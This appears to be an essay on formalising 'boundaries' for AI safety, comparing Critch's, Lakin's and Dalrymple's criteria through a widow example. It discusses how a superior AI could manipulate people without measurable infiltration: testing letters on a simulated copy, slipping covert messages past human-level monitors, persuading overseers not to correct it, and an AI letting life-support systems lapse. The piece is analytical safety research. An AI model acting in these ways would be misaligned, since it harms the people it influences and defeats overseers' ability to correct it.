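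The comparison with what would have happened otherwise can miss a crossing when two actions are each enough to cause it. Suppose two superior minds inject the widow with the same drug in the same second, and either dose alone would have had the full effect. Removing just one injection would leave her behaviour just as hard to predict, so by this test neither mind has pierced her boundary. The same problem arises in law when two people independently start fires that burn down one house. One could judge the two injections together, but then somebody has to decide which actions belong together.

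One participant in the thread came to doubt that piercing is necessarily objective, since it isn't visible from every perspective, but still thought it possible to prevent. That seems a fair description of Dalrymple's criterion. Two observers will agree on whether an action pierced a boundary if they share the same simpler model and the same idea of what would otherwise have happened, but neither the model nor that idea is simply a fact about the widow.

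### Five cases

Evan Miyazono, commenting under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, asked what toxins he could feed someone, and how much, before it became a violation. His examples were the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little alcohol, and a lot of alcohol. He also asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life, and said he couldn't think of a single compelling rule.

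The table applies the three criteria to Miyazono's cases and two others. Only two of the verdicts come from the authors. Lakin has given airborne viruses as an example of leakage, and Dalrymple has discussed the case of the surgeon.

| What happens to the widow | Lakin: infiltration | Critch: her decision rule | Dalrymple: prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She breathes in a virus particle | Violation | Violation if the illness stops her deciding as she normally does | Pierced if the illness goes beyond the ordinary |
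| A surgeon cuts out a tumour at her request | Violation | No violation | Pierced |
| She breathes carbon dioxide that a guest exhaled | Violation, but a tiny one | No violation | Not pierced |
| A host serves her gin | Depends on whether her gut is part of the boundary | The first glass is no violation, but the sixth may be | Probably not pierced while she can refuse as people normally can |
| A doctor ends her life at her request | Violation if by injection | Her rule chooses it, but it ends her rule | Pierced |

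Viruses are a harder case than they seem. Another commenter under Lakin's post pointed out that they generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in. The commenter couldn't see how this differs from taking in nutrients, at least without mentioning preferences. Counting bits doesn't help much, because in both cases the influence arrives through the cell's surface and infiltration could be zero.

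Critch's criterion can distinguish a nutrient entering a cell from a virus entering it. The cell's decision rule opens the membrane both times, but nutrients keep the cell following that rule, while a virus makes it produce more viruses. Dalrymple's criterion gives the same answer, since a model of a healthy cell predicts a fed cell well and an infected one badly. Neither criterion depends on what a cell wants, but both need a rule or model that describes a healthy cell, because an infected cell obeys the laws of physics just as a healthy one does.

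Lakin equates infiltration with violation, which, read strictly, would forbid anyone to sit in a room with the widow. A guest's breath contains about a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as outdoor air, and some of it gets into her blood. One could count the lining of her lungs as part of her boundary, but the guest would probably still affect her in some way that her senses and surfaces don't fully account for.

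A commenter in the thread argued that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. If the definition is loose, it will be easy to think of ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing anything. If it is so strict that someone can declare his entire state to be his membrane, people will have to pierce one another's membranes all the time. Whether a crossing is acceptable will then depend entirely on implied consent, and the membrane won't help to decide it.

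Another participant replied that this was a claim about all possible membranes, made without a step-by-step argument. Someone in the same thread conjectured that a membrane property chosen without reference to what is inside will very probably either let an adversary damage the inside or constrain the being so much that it damages the being's own preferences. The conjecture would supply part of the missing argument. Nobody in the thread proved it, but it fits the example of the virus and the nutrient, which could be told apart only once the criterion took account of how the cell works inside.

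Gin is a difficult case for Critch because it acts on the decision rule that is supposed to give permission. Suppose a host pours gin for a widow who has drunk too much for years. Her decision rule accepts the first glass, but by the sixth, the earlier glasses have partly shaped the rule that accepts. The closest Dalrymple comes to this case is his remark that giving people food they would have bought anyway is probably not a violation, as long as they have the typical amount of control over whether to accept. The widow may not have that control over gin. If she doesn't, pouring it for her is harder to defend than pouring it for a neighbour who does.

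Euthanasia meets Critch's first condition but fails his second, because the widow's decision rule produces the request and then stops operating for good. Her rule also stops for a few hours during an operation under general anaesthetic. One can excuse the anaesthetic by judging her rule over a month instead of an afternoon, since she'll do better with the tumour out, but no longer period excuses euthanasia. Someone who thinks a competent person may ask to die therefore has to give the first condition more weight than the second. Critch's definition of a living system suggests giving the second more weight, since it describes decisions that keep the system going.

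### Permission and its limits

In the dialogue, Dalrymple uses surgery to explain why boundaries alone aren't enough. A person may consent to a surgeon cutting into her body to remove a cancerous tumour. Without boundary protocols, she would have no way to stop an overzealous superior mind from blocking the operation, and she would die of cancer even though it had followed its rule perfectly.

Dalrymple had already accepted something close to this in 2023. According to two researchers quoted in Lakin's compilation, Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, he thought his plan probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket. He thought it would work against violence and pandemics. That limit may be tolerable in a plan for avoiding catastrophe, provided the protector doesn't also stop human surgeons from operating, which would leave people worse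 off than they are now.

Dalrymple told Lakin that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be strictly superior to his own version of boundaries. But Dalrymple didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details. He hoped Critch, perhaps with others at the coming workshop, could write down some indications of how.

It's easy enough to write a formula with a gap in it:

Unpermitted infiltration = Agg over t of (1 − c) × infiltration at step t

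Here c is 1 if the widow has permitted the crossing at that step, and 0 if she hasn't. The surgeon's knife then adds nothing to the total, while a burglar's knife counts in full. The difficulty is entirely in determining c, because in terms of information, her signature on a consent form is just a pattern in her active boundary, as a cough is, and somebody has to specify which patterns count as permission.

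The pattern also has to come from her in the right way. If an outside mind moves her hand, the formula at least registers infiltration into her active boundary. But it can miss deception and threats, because both can work through her own decision rule. Suppose she always lets in people in uniform, and a man in a gas company's uniform rings her bell. She lets him in, as her decision rule dictates, and he steals her silver. Similarly, if she reliably signs when someone raises a fist, a signature obtained by threat is also a product of her decision rule.

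In another exchange about membranes, a commenter described them as filters that their owner configures, and pointed out that manipulation or damage can lead her to admit something harmful. A reply under the compilation, apparently Lakin's, says that a patient's consent removes any conflict in the surgeon's case, but that there are many cases where consent doesn't cancel a violation. It doesn't say how to recognise them. (Whether persuasion is itself a crossing is a separate dispute.)

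Permission also has limits, as Critch's example of an electrician shows. By default, Critch says, you are a boundary between the electrician and your home, because he can affect it only through your decisions. When you let him in for repairs, the repairs become a second boundary, between him and the rest of your life. He may affect the rest of your life only through the repairs, for example by fixing the lights you use in the evening.

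Suppose an electrician finds a way to make your broken thermostat send your mother emails from your account. He has touched only the electrical equipment you let him into the house to work on, but you would still feel pretty weird about it, as Critch puts it. It wouldn't help if the email asked her to bring wire cutters for the job, because sending emails isn't part of what a thermostat is supposed to do, and your electrician isn't supposed to write to people as you.

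So a single yes or no for each moment is too crude for c. It would have to depend on who is crossing, by which route, for how long and for what purpose. Purpose is the hardest to state in terms of cause and information. A surgeon who takes a tissue sample to check for cancer may make exactly the same cut as one who takes it to sell. The difference is in their intentions, which lie within the surgeon's own boundary, so a rule that protects the patient's boundary may require somebody to look inside the surgeon's. Hospitals mostly manage with records and witnesses for human surgeons, but the supervisors of a superior mind might have to inspect its reasoning.

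Critch calls an agent with both a goal and limits on how to pursue it a *scoped consequentialist*. The scope can cover the agent's thinking as well as its actions. An electrician isn't responsible for working out how rewiring your kitchen might improve your marriage, and perhaps he isn't supposed to try. Critch thinks it would be a mistake to combine the scope and the goal into one quantity to maximise. An agent that did this could weigh each limit against its goal and cross the limit whenever the expected benefit was large enough.

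Critch is relaxed about small crossings. If an electrician overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and makes a joke about it, he has stepped outside his scope of work, but you needn't complain to his employer. Critch even sees some comfort in finding that someone can cross a boundary slightly without doing harm. Most human relationships probably need that leeway, but a superior mind would need somebody to tell it how far it could go before a crossing stopped being small.

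### How much leakage is too much?

No real boundary keeps infiltration at zero. At sea level, roughly one muon (a particle that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere) passes through each square centimetre of the widow's head every minute. Muons don't enter through her eyes or ears, and the viscera, as Critch defines them, include every physical detail, so each muon that disturbs an atom in her brain is infiltration. Somebody therefore has to choose a way to combine many small leaks into one number, and then set a limit above zero.

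Critch leaves this choice open, suggesting an average over time, a discounted average (which gives later steps less weight) or the maximum. Suppose an observer watches the widow for 10,000 steps. In one case, a single crossing carries 1 bit and nothing else gets in. In another, 0.0001 bits leak in at every step. Both add up to 1 bit. The discounted average in this table gives each step 0.1 per cent less weight than the one before it, and the weights add up to about 1.

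| Leak | Average | Maximum | Discounted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit at the first step | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 bit halfway through | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.000007 |
| 0.0001 bits at every step | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The average gives no way to tell a stabbing from a draught. A single crossing also adds less to the average as the period grows. Over eighty years divided into milliseconds, one 1-bit crossing averages 0.0000000000004 bits per step, so a mind could make a great many crossings and still keep the average low. The maximum does register a single crossing, but a mind can lower it by spreading the same influence over many steps. The discounted average rewards delay, which is strange for a moral rule, because the same crossing counts for about 150 times less if the mind waits until halfway through the period.

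A limit on the total amount that crosses the boundary would stop both the waiting and the spreading. But muons and guests alone would reach that limit unless the definition subtracted what would have got in anyway. Dalrymple's definition has the advantage of doing this, because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

None of these methods deals with the deeper trouble, which is that bits don't measure harm. Suppose a superior mind has a device that can stop the widow's heart, and at every step it triggers the device with a probability of one in a million, using a random source that she can't observe. The infiltration per step is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads one time in a million:

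H(0.000001) ≈ 0.00002 bits

That is a fifth of the constant leak in the table. If a step lasts one second, she has about a 65 per cent chance of dying within twelve days. A working cochlear implant might bring in thousands of bits a second and only benefit her. Weighting each bit by the damage it does would require a theory of damage, and Critch wanted to define boundaries without first settling what is good or bad for people.

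Nozick starts from rights and reaches the same question in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a line in moral space around each person, and asks whether others are forbidden to cross it or may do so if they pay compensation. He then considers actions that only might cross the line, and asks how small the probability of a rights violation must be before imposing the risk is no longer itself a violation. If no probability is small enough, nobody may drive a car or fly an aeroplane over a house.

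Nozick argues that the natural-rights tradition can't decide which risks to forbid by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and setting a threshold. In that tradition, stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so the threshold could be no higher than the value of a pin, and nearly every risk of death exceeds that. He finds it hard to imagine any principled place for the tradition to draw the line. Critch's approach has the same difficulty, and it also leaves unclear what is being measured, which for Nozick was harm.

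Nozick argues against allowing all crossings on the condition that victims are fully compensated, meaning left no worse off than if the crossing hadn't happened. One reason is that people will be afraid if they know anyone may break their arms and then pay compensation, and payments to those whose arms get broken do nothing for the others who spent the year worrying. Another reason concerns who gets the benefit of the crossing.

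Suppose a superior mind values a sample of the widow's blood at £1,000, and £20 would fully compensate her for giving it. If the mind may take the sample and compensate her, she gets £20. If it has to ask first, and they split the gain equally, she gets £510. The right to refuse is worth £490 to her, even though the mind gets the blood either way.

A duty to compensate restrains a neighbour only imperfectly, and it would hardly restrain a superior mind. The neighbour will hesitate over a crossing that costs him £20, but a mind that controls most of an economy could pay everyone's price for every crossing without noticing the expense.

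Nozick also thought that people who forbid a merely risky activity may owe compensation to those they restrict. In his example, others forbid an epileptic to drive, although he might never have hurt anyone, and they must compensate him for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, if a protector confined the widow's lodger to his room because he had a dangerous virus, the people it protected would owe him compensation. Criteria based only on whether someone crossed the widow's boundary leave out the burden on others of staying away from it.

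Small leaks can also come from many sources at once. A commenter under Lakin's post imagined an AI system that adds a harmless amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere, and then a billion such systems, which together make the planet uninhabitable. A limit on what each system does to the widow would prevent this only if it took account of how many systems there are. The limit has to apply to all of them together, and there has to be some way to divide it among them, as there is with fishing quotas.

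In practice, societies pick thresholds and argue about them. A participant in the thread thought that people who find others distracting should usually become less distractible, partly because other agents can exploit you if you let them tell you where their boundaries are. But society has agreed that nobody should blow an airhorn in your ear, and we blame anyone who does. Miyazono similarly suggested building AI systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. That would give a superior mind usable limits for noise, radiation and alcohol. But those limits mostly come from a world in which few people have any reason to push all of them to the maximum at once, and a superior mind might have such a reason.

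### Taking information out of a person

A superior mind could also read the widow's thoughts without interfering with her body or decisions. Critch counts this loss of privacy as exfiltration, an outward crossing. Lakin says that keeping track of exfiltration "may also be useful", but that he needs to think more about it. He defines a violation as infiltration, so a scanner that recorded her every thought without putting anything in would not commit a violation. He has also doubted that anyone except the person herself can reasonably prevent exfiltration.

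Dalrymple's definition arguably does better here, because his rival model may contain arrows across the boundary in either direction. Suppose somebody uses the scanner to project the widow's private thoughts onto the wall of the town hall. A model in which her thoughts reach the world only through her actions will be bad at predicting what appears on the wall, and the rival will be good at it, so the scanner has pierced her boundary. On this reading, which he doesn't spell out, stealing a secret is the same kind of event as planting a thought.

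Critch's paramecia example suggests that taking information out of the widow is innocent if her decision rule opens the way for it, as when she describes a pain to her doctor. But people also reveal things without deciding to, as when she blushes at a mention of her sister. Her viscera control the blush, so it belongs to the active boundary, and the information it reveals leaves by the permitted route. A superior mind that watched her face for a month might learn nearly everything it could learn from a scanner, without any exfiltration. So either privacy is more than the absence of exfiltration, or people have much less of it than they suppose.

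The amount of information that crosses a person's boundary is a poor guide to whether the crossing wrongs her, whether the information is going out or coming in. She might happily publish a record of her heartbeat, which contains a great many bits, but revealing the single bit of whether she is hiding a frightened neighbour in her cellar could put the neighbour in danger.

In the dialogue with Dalrymple, Lakin says other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed brain scan of someone and could simulate it, he says, that person would not be sovereign from your perspective, and the abstraction of boundaries would fail.

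If that were right, a person's boundary would depend on who is observing them. The widow would have a boundary in relation to her neighbour but not to a mind that had scanned her, so she would lose her protection against the agents she most needs it against. This dependence would also defeat Dalrymple's hope that boundaries could make an AI system count humans as players however well it predicts them.

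Critch's definition doesn't have this consequence, at least for the inward direction. A simulation of the widow in a distant computer adds no arrow from the computer to her brain. Someone who already knows the full state of her body and senses learns nothing more about her next thought by looking at the simulation, so infiltration stays at zero. Similarly, her sister can predict what she will say about most things without controlling her life.

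The simulation makes everything the mind is still free to do more powerful. The mind could test ten thousand letters on the copy and send her the one that worked. If the copy is detailed enough to think and feel as she does, it may also be a person, with its own boundary that lies entirely inside the mind's hardware.

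## Whether information flowing inward counts as a crossing

If a superior mind tests ten thousand letters on a simulation of the widow and sends her the one that worked, the letter reaches her through her eyes, which are part of the passive boundary. It therefore adds nothing to infiltration as Critch defines it, whatever the letter makes her do.

### Control without infiltration

A single bit is enough to show the problem. A superior mind chooses M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and shows it to the widow. One step later her perception P copies M, and one step after that her viscera copy P:

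M → P → V′

Infiltration at the last step is:

I(V′; E | V, A, P) = H(V′ | V, A, P) − H(V′ | V, A, P, E) = 0 − 0 = 0

P determines V′, so once P is known, the environment gives no further information about V′. Yet the mind's choice completely determined the widow's state. The two share 1 bit of information, which is all the uncertainty there was. An implant that copied M straight into her brain would leave her in the same state but would count as 1 bit of infiltration.

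Real people don't simply copy what they see, but a mind that knows someone's present state can still handle a more complicated response. Suppose the widow's mood each evening is equally likely to be low or high, and that her mood and a note put through her door together determine whether she drinks.

| Her mood | Funny note | Sad note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | She drinks | She doesn't |
| High | She doesn't | She drinks |

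A neighbour who doesn't know her mood can't influence her drinking this way, because she drinks half the time whichever note he sends. The note and the outcome therefore share no information. A mind that knows her mood can keep her from ever drinking by sending the right note every evening. The note and the outcome still share no information, because an outcome that never varies has no uncertainty to reduce. To detect the control, you would have to ask what would have happened if the mind had wanted her to drink.

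The neighbour and the mind have the same two notes, but the mind can control her because it knows more about her, and only for that reason. A rule that kept it from learning her secrets would therefore also give her some protection against its letters.

### Why her own decision rule doesn't protect her

Critch's account of permission doesn't solve this problem. It requires a crossing to accord with the person's decision rule, but that rule specifies a response to every possible perception, including lies and threats. The widow who let in a thief wearing the gas company's uniform was therefore still following her rule.

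Critch also requires that the rule keep fitting afterwards. This would count against a message that drove her to suicide. It applies less to a message that changed her convictions, because her convictions are part of V, and a sufficiently general rule already covers what she would do with any convictions she might have. A narrower rule that describes her as a woman who buys gin on Tuesdays and avoids her sister would stop fitting whether somebody manipulated her into sobriety or the sisters had an honest talk and made up.

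This leaves a dilemma. If nothing that comes through the senses can violate a boundary, a superior mind may lie to the widow, frighten her and flatter her as much as it likes, but if everything does, nobody may talk to her, even to warn her that her house is on fire.

In *agent membranes and formalizing safety*, Lakin writes that a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can hold off informational manipulation, but he proposes to measure piercing by infiltration, which is zero for a lie that a person reads. He has also described a person's interpretation of what she perceives as an informational boundary. That puts the boundary further in than her eyes, so a lie crosses it when she believes it, but unfortunately so does any truth she believes.

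### How far words can move people

The practical importance of the dilemma depends on how much words alone can affect a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then chatted with either an AI model or a human persuader, without learning which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the proposals and had spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuaders could win prizes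 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

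In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and his co-authors followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

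So these models fell far short of the total control in the one-bit example. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently. But a short-lived effect can still do lasting damage. If somebody persuades the widow to sign over her house, changing her mind months later won't help her much.

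The AI models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

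This makes it harder to recognise manipulation by its form or by how it feels, because the most effective way of persuading these people looked and felt to them like being given information.

### A virus, some sugar, a remark and an airhorn

Four simpler inputs help to compare possible tests: a virus that a cell lets in, sugar that it lets in as a nutrient, a remark that breaks the widow's concentration, and an airhorn that somebody sets off beside her head. None of these necessarily produces any infiltration.

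| Input | Information it carries | Shaped to get a response? | Outside ordinary conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virus | A great deal | Yes, by natural selection | Yes, for a healthy cell |
| Sugar | Almost none | Not in itself | No |
| Distracting remark | A moderate amount | Sometimes | No |
| Airhorn | Almost none | Usually | Yes |

The amount of information distinguishes a virus entering a cell from a sugar molecule entering it. A viral genome of 10,000 letters, each one of four possible kinds, can carry up to 20,000 bits of instructions, whereas one sugar molecule is like another. But some vaccines also deliver a genetic message that the cell reads and carries out, and judging by the amount of information would make a spoken remark worse than an airhorn blast, because the remark carries more.

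The virus also differs from the sugar in that it was shaped to get a response, since natural selection favoured viruses whose surfaces fit the cell's receptors. But natural selection also made fruit sweet, because animals that ate it spread the seeds. If the widow eats a pear, she is responding in the way that helped the pear tree's ancestors reproduce, and nobody would call that an attack.

The last column is roughly Dalrymple's test, which classifies all four inputs correctly. He is less sure about advertising. A commenter asked whether it would be piercing to offer you a bad trade if you would accept it because of an advertisement you had just seen. Dalrymple answered "definitely not", because the person making the offer didn't corrupt the tendency it exploits. If the same person also showed you the advertisement, his answer was "maybe". An unprecedented *superstimulus*, an artificial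 stimulus stronger than anything people normally meet, would pierce the boundary. Familiar kinds of advertising would not, although he thinks they are already pretty bad, and he calls this a weak point of the concept.

The weakness may get worse with time, because what counts as ordinary can change. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If a model of typical human life includes those conversations, persuasion that would have been extraordinary ten years earlier becomes part of the baseline, and a superior mind is free to use it. Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would eventually leave much of harmless modern life outside it.

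### Limiting the number of bits

A limit on how much a superior mind may tell the widow has some experimental support. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and his co-authors made some of the AI models write at a debater's pace, with replies of about 50 words after about 92 seconds. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' advantage over the coached debaters vanished, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

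A speed limit would therefore remove the kind of advantage these models had. The widow would still face something as persuasive as a world-class debater that never gets tired. The limit would also do little about a mind whose advantage lies in choosing what to say, because a doctor's true answer to "Is it cancer?" is one bit, the same as a false answer.

Measuring the effect on the listener in bits doesn't help either. Suppose that half of a group of opponents talk to an AI model and half to a human, and that 48 per cent of the first half and 30 per cent of the second end up in favour. Knowing which kind of persuader somebody had then reduces the uncertainty about her final view by:

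H(0.39) − ½ [H(0.48) + H(0.30)] ≈ 0.025 bits

Here H is the binary entropy, and 0.39 is the share of the whole group in favour. Even a limit as low as 0.03 bits per person would permit a difference of 18 people in every hundred, which could easily decide a referendum.

### Asking how the sender chose the message

Another possibility is to look at why the mind sent this message and not another. One can ask whether the message would have been different if the facts had been different but the widow's reactions the same, and whether it would have been different if her reactions had been different but the facts the same.

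A flatterer's message depends on how the listener will react and hardly at all on the facts, while the reverse is true of a weather forecaster's. This clear difference fits most people's sense of what is wrong with flattery. But a good teacher's message depends on both, since she says only what is true and picks examples her pupil will grasp. So does the honest letter that makes the widow stop drinking.

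One could add that the teacher wants her pupil to be able to judge for himself, whereas the mind has already decided what the widow is to do. By that standard, the AI persuaders in the experiments would be at fault, because they had to argue for an assigned proposal. So would a doctor who has decided that the widow should take her antibiotics and looks for the best way to say so, though most people want doctors to do that.

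Perhaps the amount of searching matters more than the aim. Suppose one honest letter in a thousand would make the widow stop drinking. The chance that a sender who tries n unrelated letters on an accurate copy of her will find at least one that works is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Letters tried on the copy | Chance of finding one that works |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

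A friend who considers ten ways to word a letter belongs in the second row, except that she has no accurate copy of the reader to test them on. A limit on searching would allow the friend's letter but stop the mind's, even if the two letters were the same. This comes closest to explaining why the honest letter is disturbing, since nothing in its text is objectionable.

The limit would be difficult to enforce. The letter doesn't show how many others the mind rejected, so somebody would have to inspect the mind's reasoning. The search may also have happened long before, during training. If training on millions of conversations has taught the mind which sentences work on lonely people who drink, it can write an effective letter at the first attempt without comparing alternatives. A virus doesn't compare alternatives either, because the search happened over generations of its ancestors.

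### Closing the channel

Vladimir Nesov wrote that it doesn't help very much to be sure that an attacker can get in only through the "attack surface", the part of a system open to outsiders, and not through an unforeseen side channel. Zero infiltration gives that assurance, but the widow could know that nobody had put anything in her water or her brain and still have no defence against what came in her post.

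Nesov thinks of a membrane as a filter that the person behind it configures, so manipulation is dangerous beyond its immediate effect because it can change the filter. Suppose the widow throws away unsigned letters. If one letter convinces her that unsigned letters come from a shy admirer, she will change her rule and read all the later ones.

Nesov adds that an agent can bring an attacker inside without receiving it as a message. An agent that tries to understand its surroundings builds an internal model of them, and if they contain a malicious computation, the model may be good enough to run it. Nesov compares this to inventing your own Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) from clues and guesses, then releasing it at home. He considers this a clearer case of the defender being at fault. Human brains, including the widow's, probably can't model others faithfully enough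 for this, but people do sometimes talk themselves into things by imagining what somebody else must be thinking.

His practical remedy is to take no input. An agent could live inside a "blind computation" that contains only safe things, possibly until it has grown up enough to face the outside. He argues that humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out hidden vulnerabilities. Unless a superintelligent environment already filters what reaches them, the only responsible course might be to go completely blind for a very long time.

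In Critch's diagram, this removes the arrow from the environment to the passive boundary. It protects the widow from every letter, but it also cuts her off from everything else she might see or hear. Lakin, in *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?*, compares protecting people from outside to keeping a child indoors all day, which he calls "kind of lame". The remedy is also incomplete by Nesov's own account, because a blind computation still needs hardware, and whoever controls the hardware can turn it off. She would therefore need at least a little kindness from the environment she was hiding from.

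### Forbidding the mind to speak

Dalrymple would put the restriction on the mind. His test for piercing may let manipulation through, so he suggests two additional criteria for psychological harm, including harm from persuasion beyond human ability.

One proposal is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans. AI systems of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would examine each action the superhuman system proposed. They could reject any action that they could meaningfully interpret as a message with more than trivial content. The superhuman system could not send a widow letters, for example, but it might still repair her roof.

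A commenter replied that the ban was probably not a realistic option, because countries and companies were already using AI systems against one another in economic competition, and advertisers had a direct incentive to break it. A ban looks even harder now, because the models that out-argued debating champions belong to the same families as the chatbots people use to plan holidays. A government could forbid only the most autonomous systems to speak, but these experiments show that a system people use as an ordinary tool can be more persuasive than experts.

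The supervisors would also have to recognise a message when they saw one. A superior mind might leave a photograph of the widow's sister where she will find it, or have a lorry with the sister's surname on its side pass her window every morning. To a human-level supervisor, a delivery is just a delivery. (Influence through material conditions, such as which shops are open, needs no message at all.)

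More seriously, a complete ban on communication makes Critch's version of boundaries almost unusable for the minds it was supposed to govern, because boundary protocols mostly consist of asking. A mind that may not communicate can't ask the widow whether she wants her roof repaired. Human intermediaries could ask on its behalf, as hospital staff do for a surgeon, but the mind would still need a way to tell them what to ask.

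Dalrymple also suggests using a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven. Applying it requires a model in which human mental states are beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple says is certainly not completely accurate as science. That may not matter much in clear cases such as the forged letter, which gives the widow a false belief about who wrote it on any reasonable account of belief. But a test for deception doesn't apply to the honest letter, so it would have to be combined with some other restriction.

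### Strengthening the person

Lakin would rather make the person harder to manipulate. *Protecting agent boundaries* recommends reducing people's unhelpful cognitive biases and emotional insecurities, and giving them AI assistants that filter potentially hostile information. He thinks this leaves people more autonomous than outside protection does.

The experiments suggest that education alone would give only a little protection. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. Warning labels may not help much either, since Hackenburg and his co-authors cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

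A filtering assistant could probably do more, since it could check 37 claims in the time the widow takes to read one, and it wouldn't be lonely. But whoever controls the filter controls what she perceives. In the example with the two notes, an assistant that knew her mood and only chose which note to pass on would have as much power over her drinking as the mind that wrote them. She would have to trust the assistant more than she trusts her post, and a superior mind that wanted to influence her would have good reason to try to influence the assistant first.

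A commenter asked Lakin what a "threat" is in general, and he replied that he wasn't immediately sure how to define it. An assistant meant to filter threats needs some definition, and it must distinguish informing from manipulating as much as a superior mind does.

### Opening oneself to a change of preference

Critch writes that beliefs and preferences "slosh" around between people, who often believe things simply because those nearby do. He suggests that a possible example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people agreed with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the length of a line. He thinks that absorbing one another's preferences helps people cooperate.

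If a person's preferences normally come from outside, a protector can't look for an original, untouched set to preserve. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* argues that preferences are layered and partly constructed through interaction, and that persistent, personalised AI systems increasingly help shape them. It proposes treating alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop over time. This describes the widow more realistically than a fixed list of wants would, but anyone who adopts it has to ask who does the controlling.

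Critch makes a narrower demand, that an AI system not interfere too much with a human's thinking about whether to correct it. He explicitly includes interference with her perceptions, so he is asking for more than low infiltration. The restriction makes sense because the system has a stake in the decision and could persuade its overseers not to correct it. It is also easier to apply than a general ban on speech. But a system barred from discussing its own shutdown couldn't warn anyone that a patient's ventilator depends on it, and "too much" still needs a definition.

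Critch also has an idea that would cover deception more generally. People make decisions using simplified models of the world, which are useful as long as their predictions roughly match what happens. He regards it as a kind of boundary violation when an AI system acts in a way that makes details left out of these models matter and the models stop working, because people can then no longer choose actions for the effects they want.

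The forged letter damages the widow's understanding in this way. She reads that her sister longs to see her, takes the train, and learns that her sister didn't write the letter. A surprise party also makes her predictions wrong, so the idea has to allow for scale. The honest letter makes her model of the world more accurate, so whatever is wrong with it must be something other than damage to her understanding.

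Critch's remark that letting somebody change your preferences opens a boundary suggests that consent might be what matters, as with surgery. If the widow asks a superior mind to argue her out of drinking, it is doing what she asked when it sends her the letter, but the same letter is an intrusion if she has told it to leave her alone. Unlike the tests based on the message itself, a consent test would give her a say, and it would let her withdraw permission if she disliked what was happening to her.

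Requiring permission before influencing someone is too strict for ordinary life, where much good influence arrives uninvited. A widow's sister doesn't need permission to write and apologise. The requirement could apply only to superior minds, because the sister can't search through ten thousand apologies for the one most likely to work. But a superior mind would still have to ask the widow for permission to persuade her, and it could search through ten thousand ways of asking for the one most likely to get a yes.

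## Controlling a person's surroundings without touching the person

A superior mind can stop a widow from drinking without persuading her, by buying the corner shop and removing the gin. It sends her no message and puts nothing into her body. She sees the empty shelf and goes home. Whatever she thinks next follows from what she saw and what was already in her mind, so infiltration is zero. The previous owner sold willingly, so the purchase doesn't cross his boundary either.

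This loss is small because she could take the bus to another shop. But the method works just as well on her food, her front door and her family, and people discussing Lakin's proposal soon thought of such cases.

### Concrete, hunger and hidden victims

A commenter under *agent membranes and formalizing safety* asked whether someone would pierce your membrane by enclosing your house in concrete while you were in it, or by destroying all your food sources without touching your body. Another participant gave the examples of killing a person's family or isolating him. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about AI systems that successfully pursue badly chosen goals, added a case in which somebody creates minds that the victim would care about and hurts them without ever telling him. A commenter under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits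 until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive.

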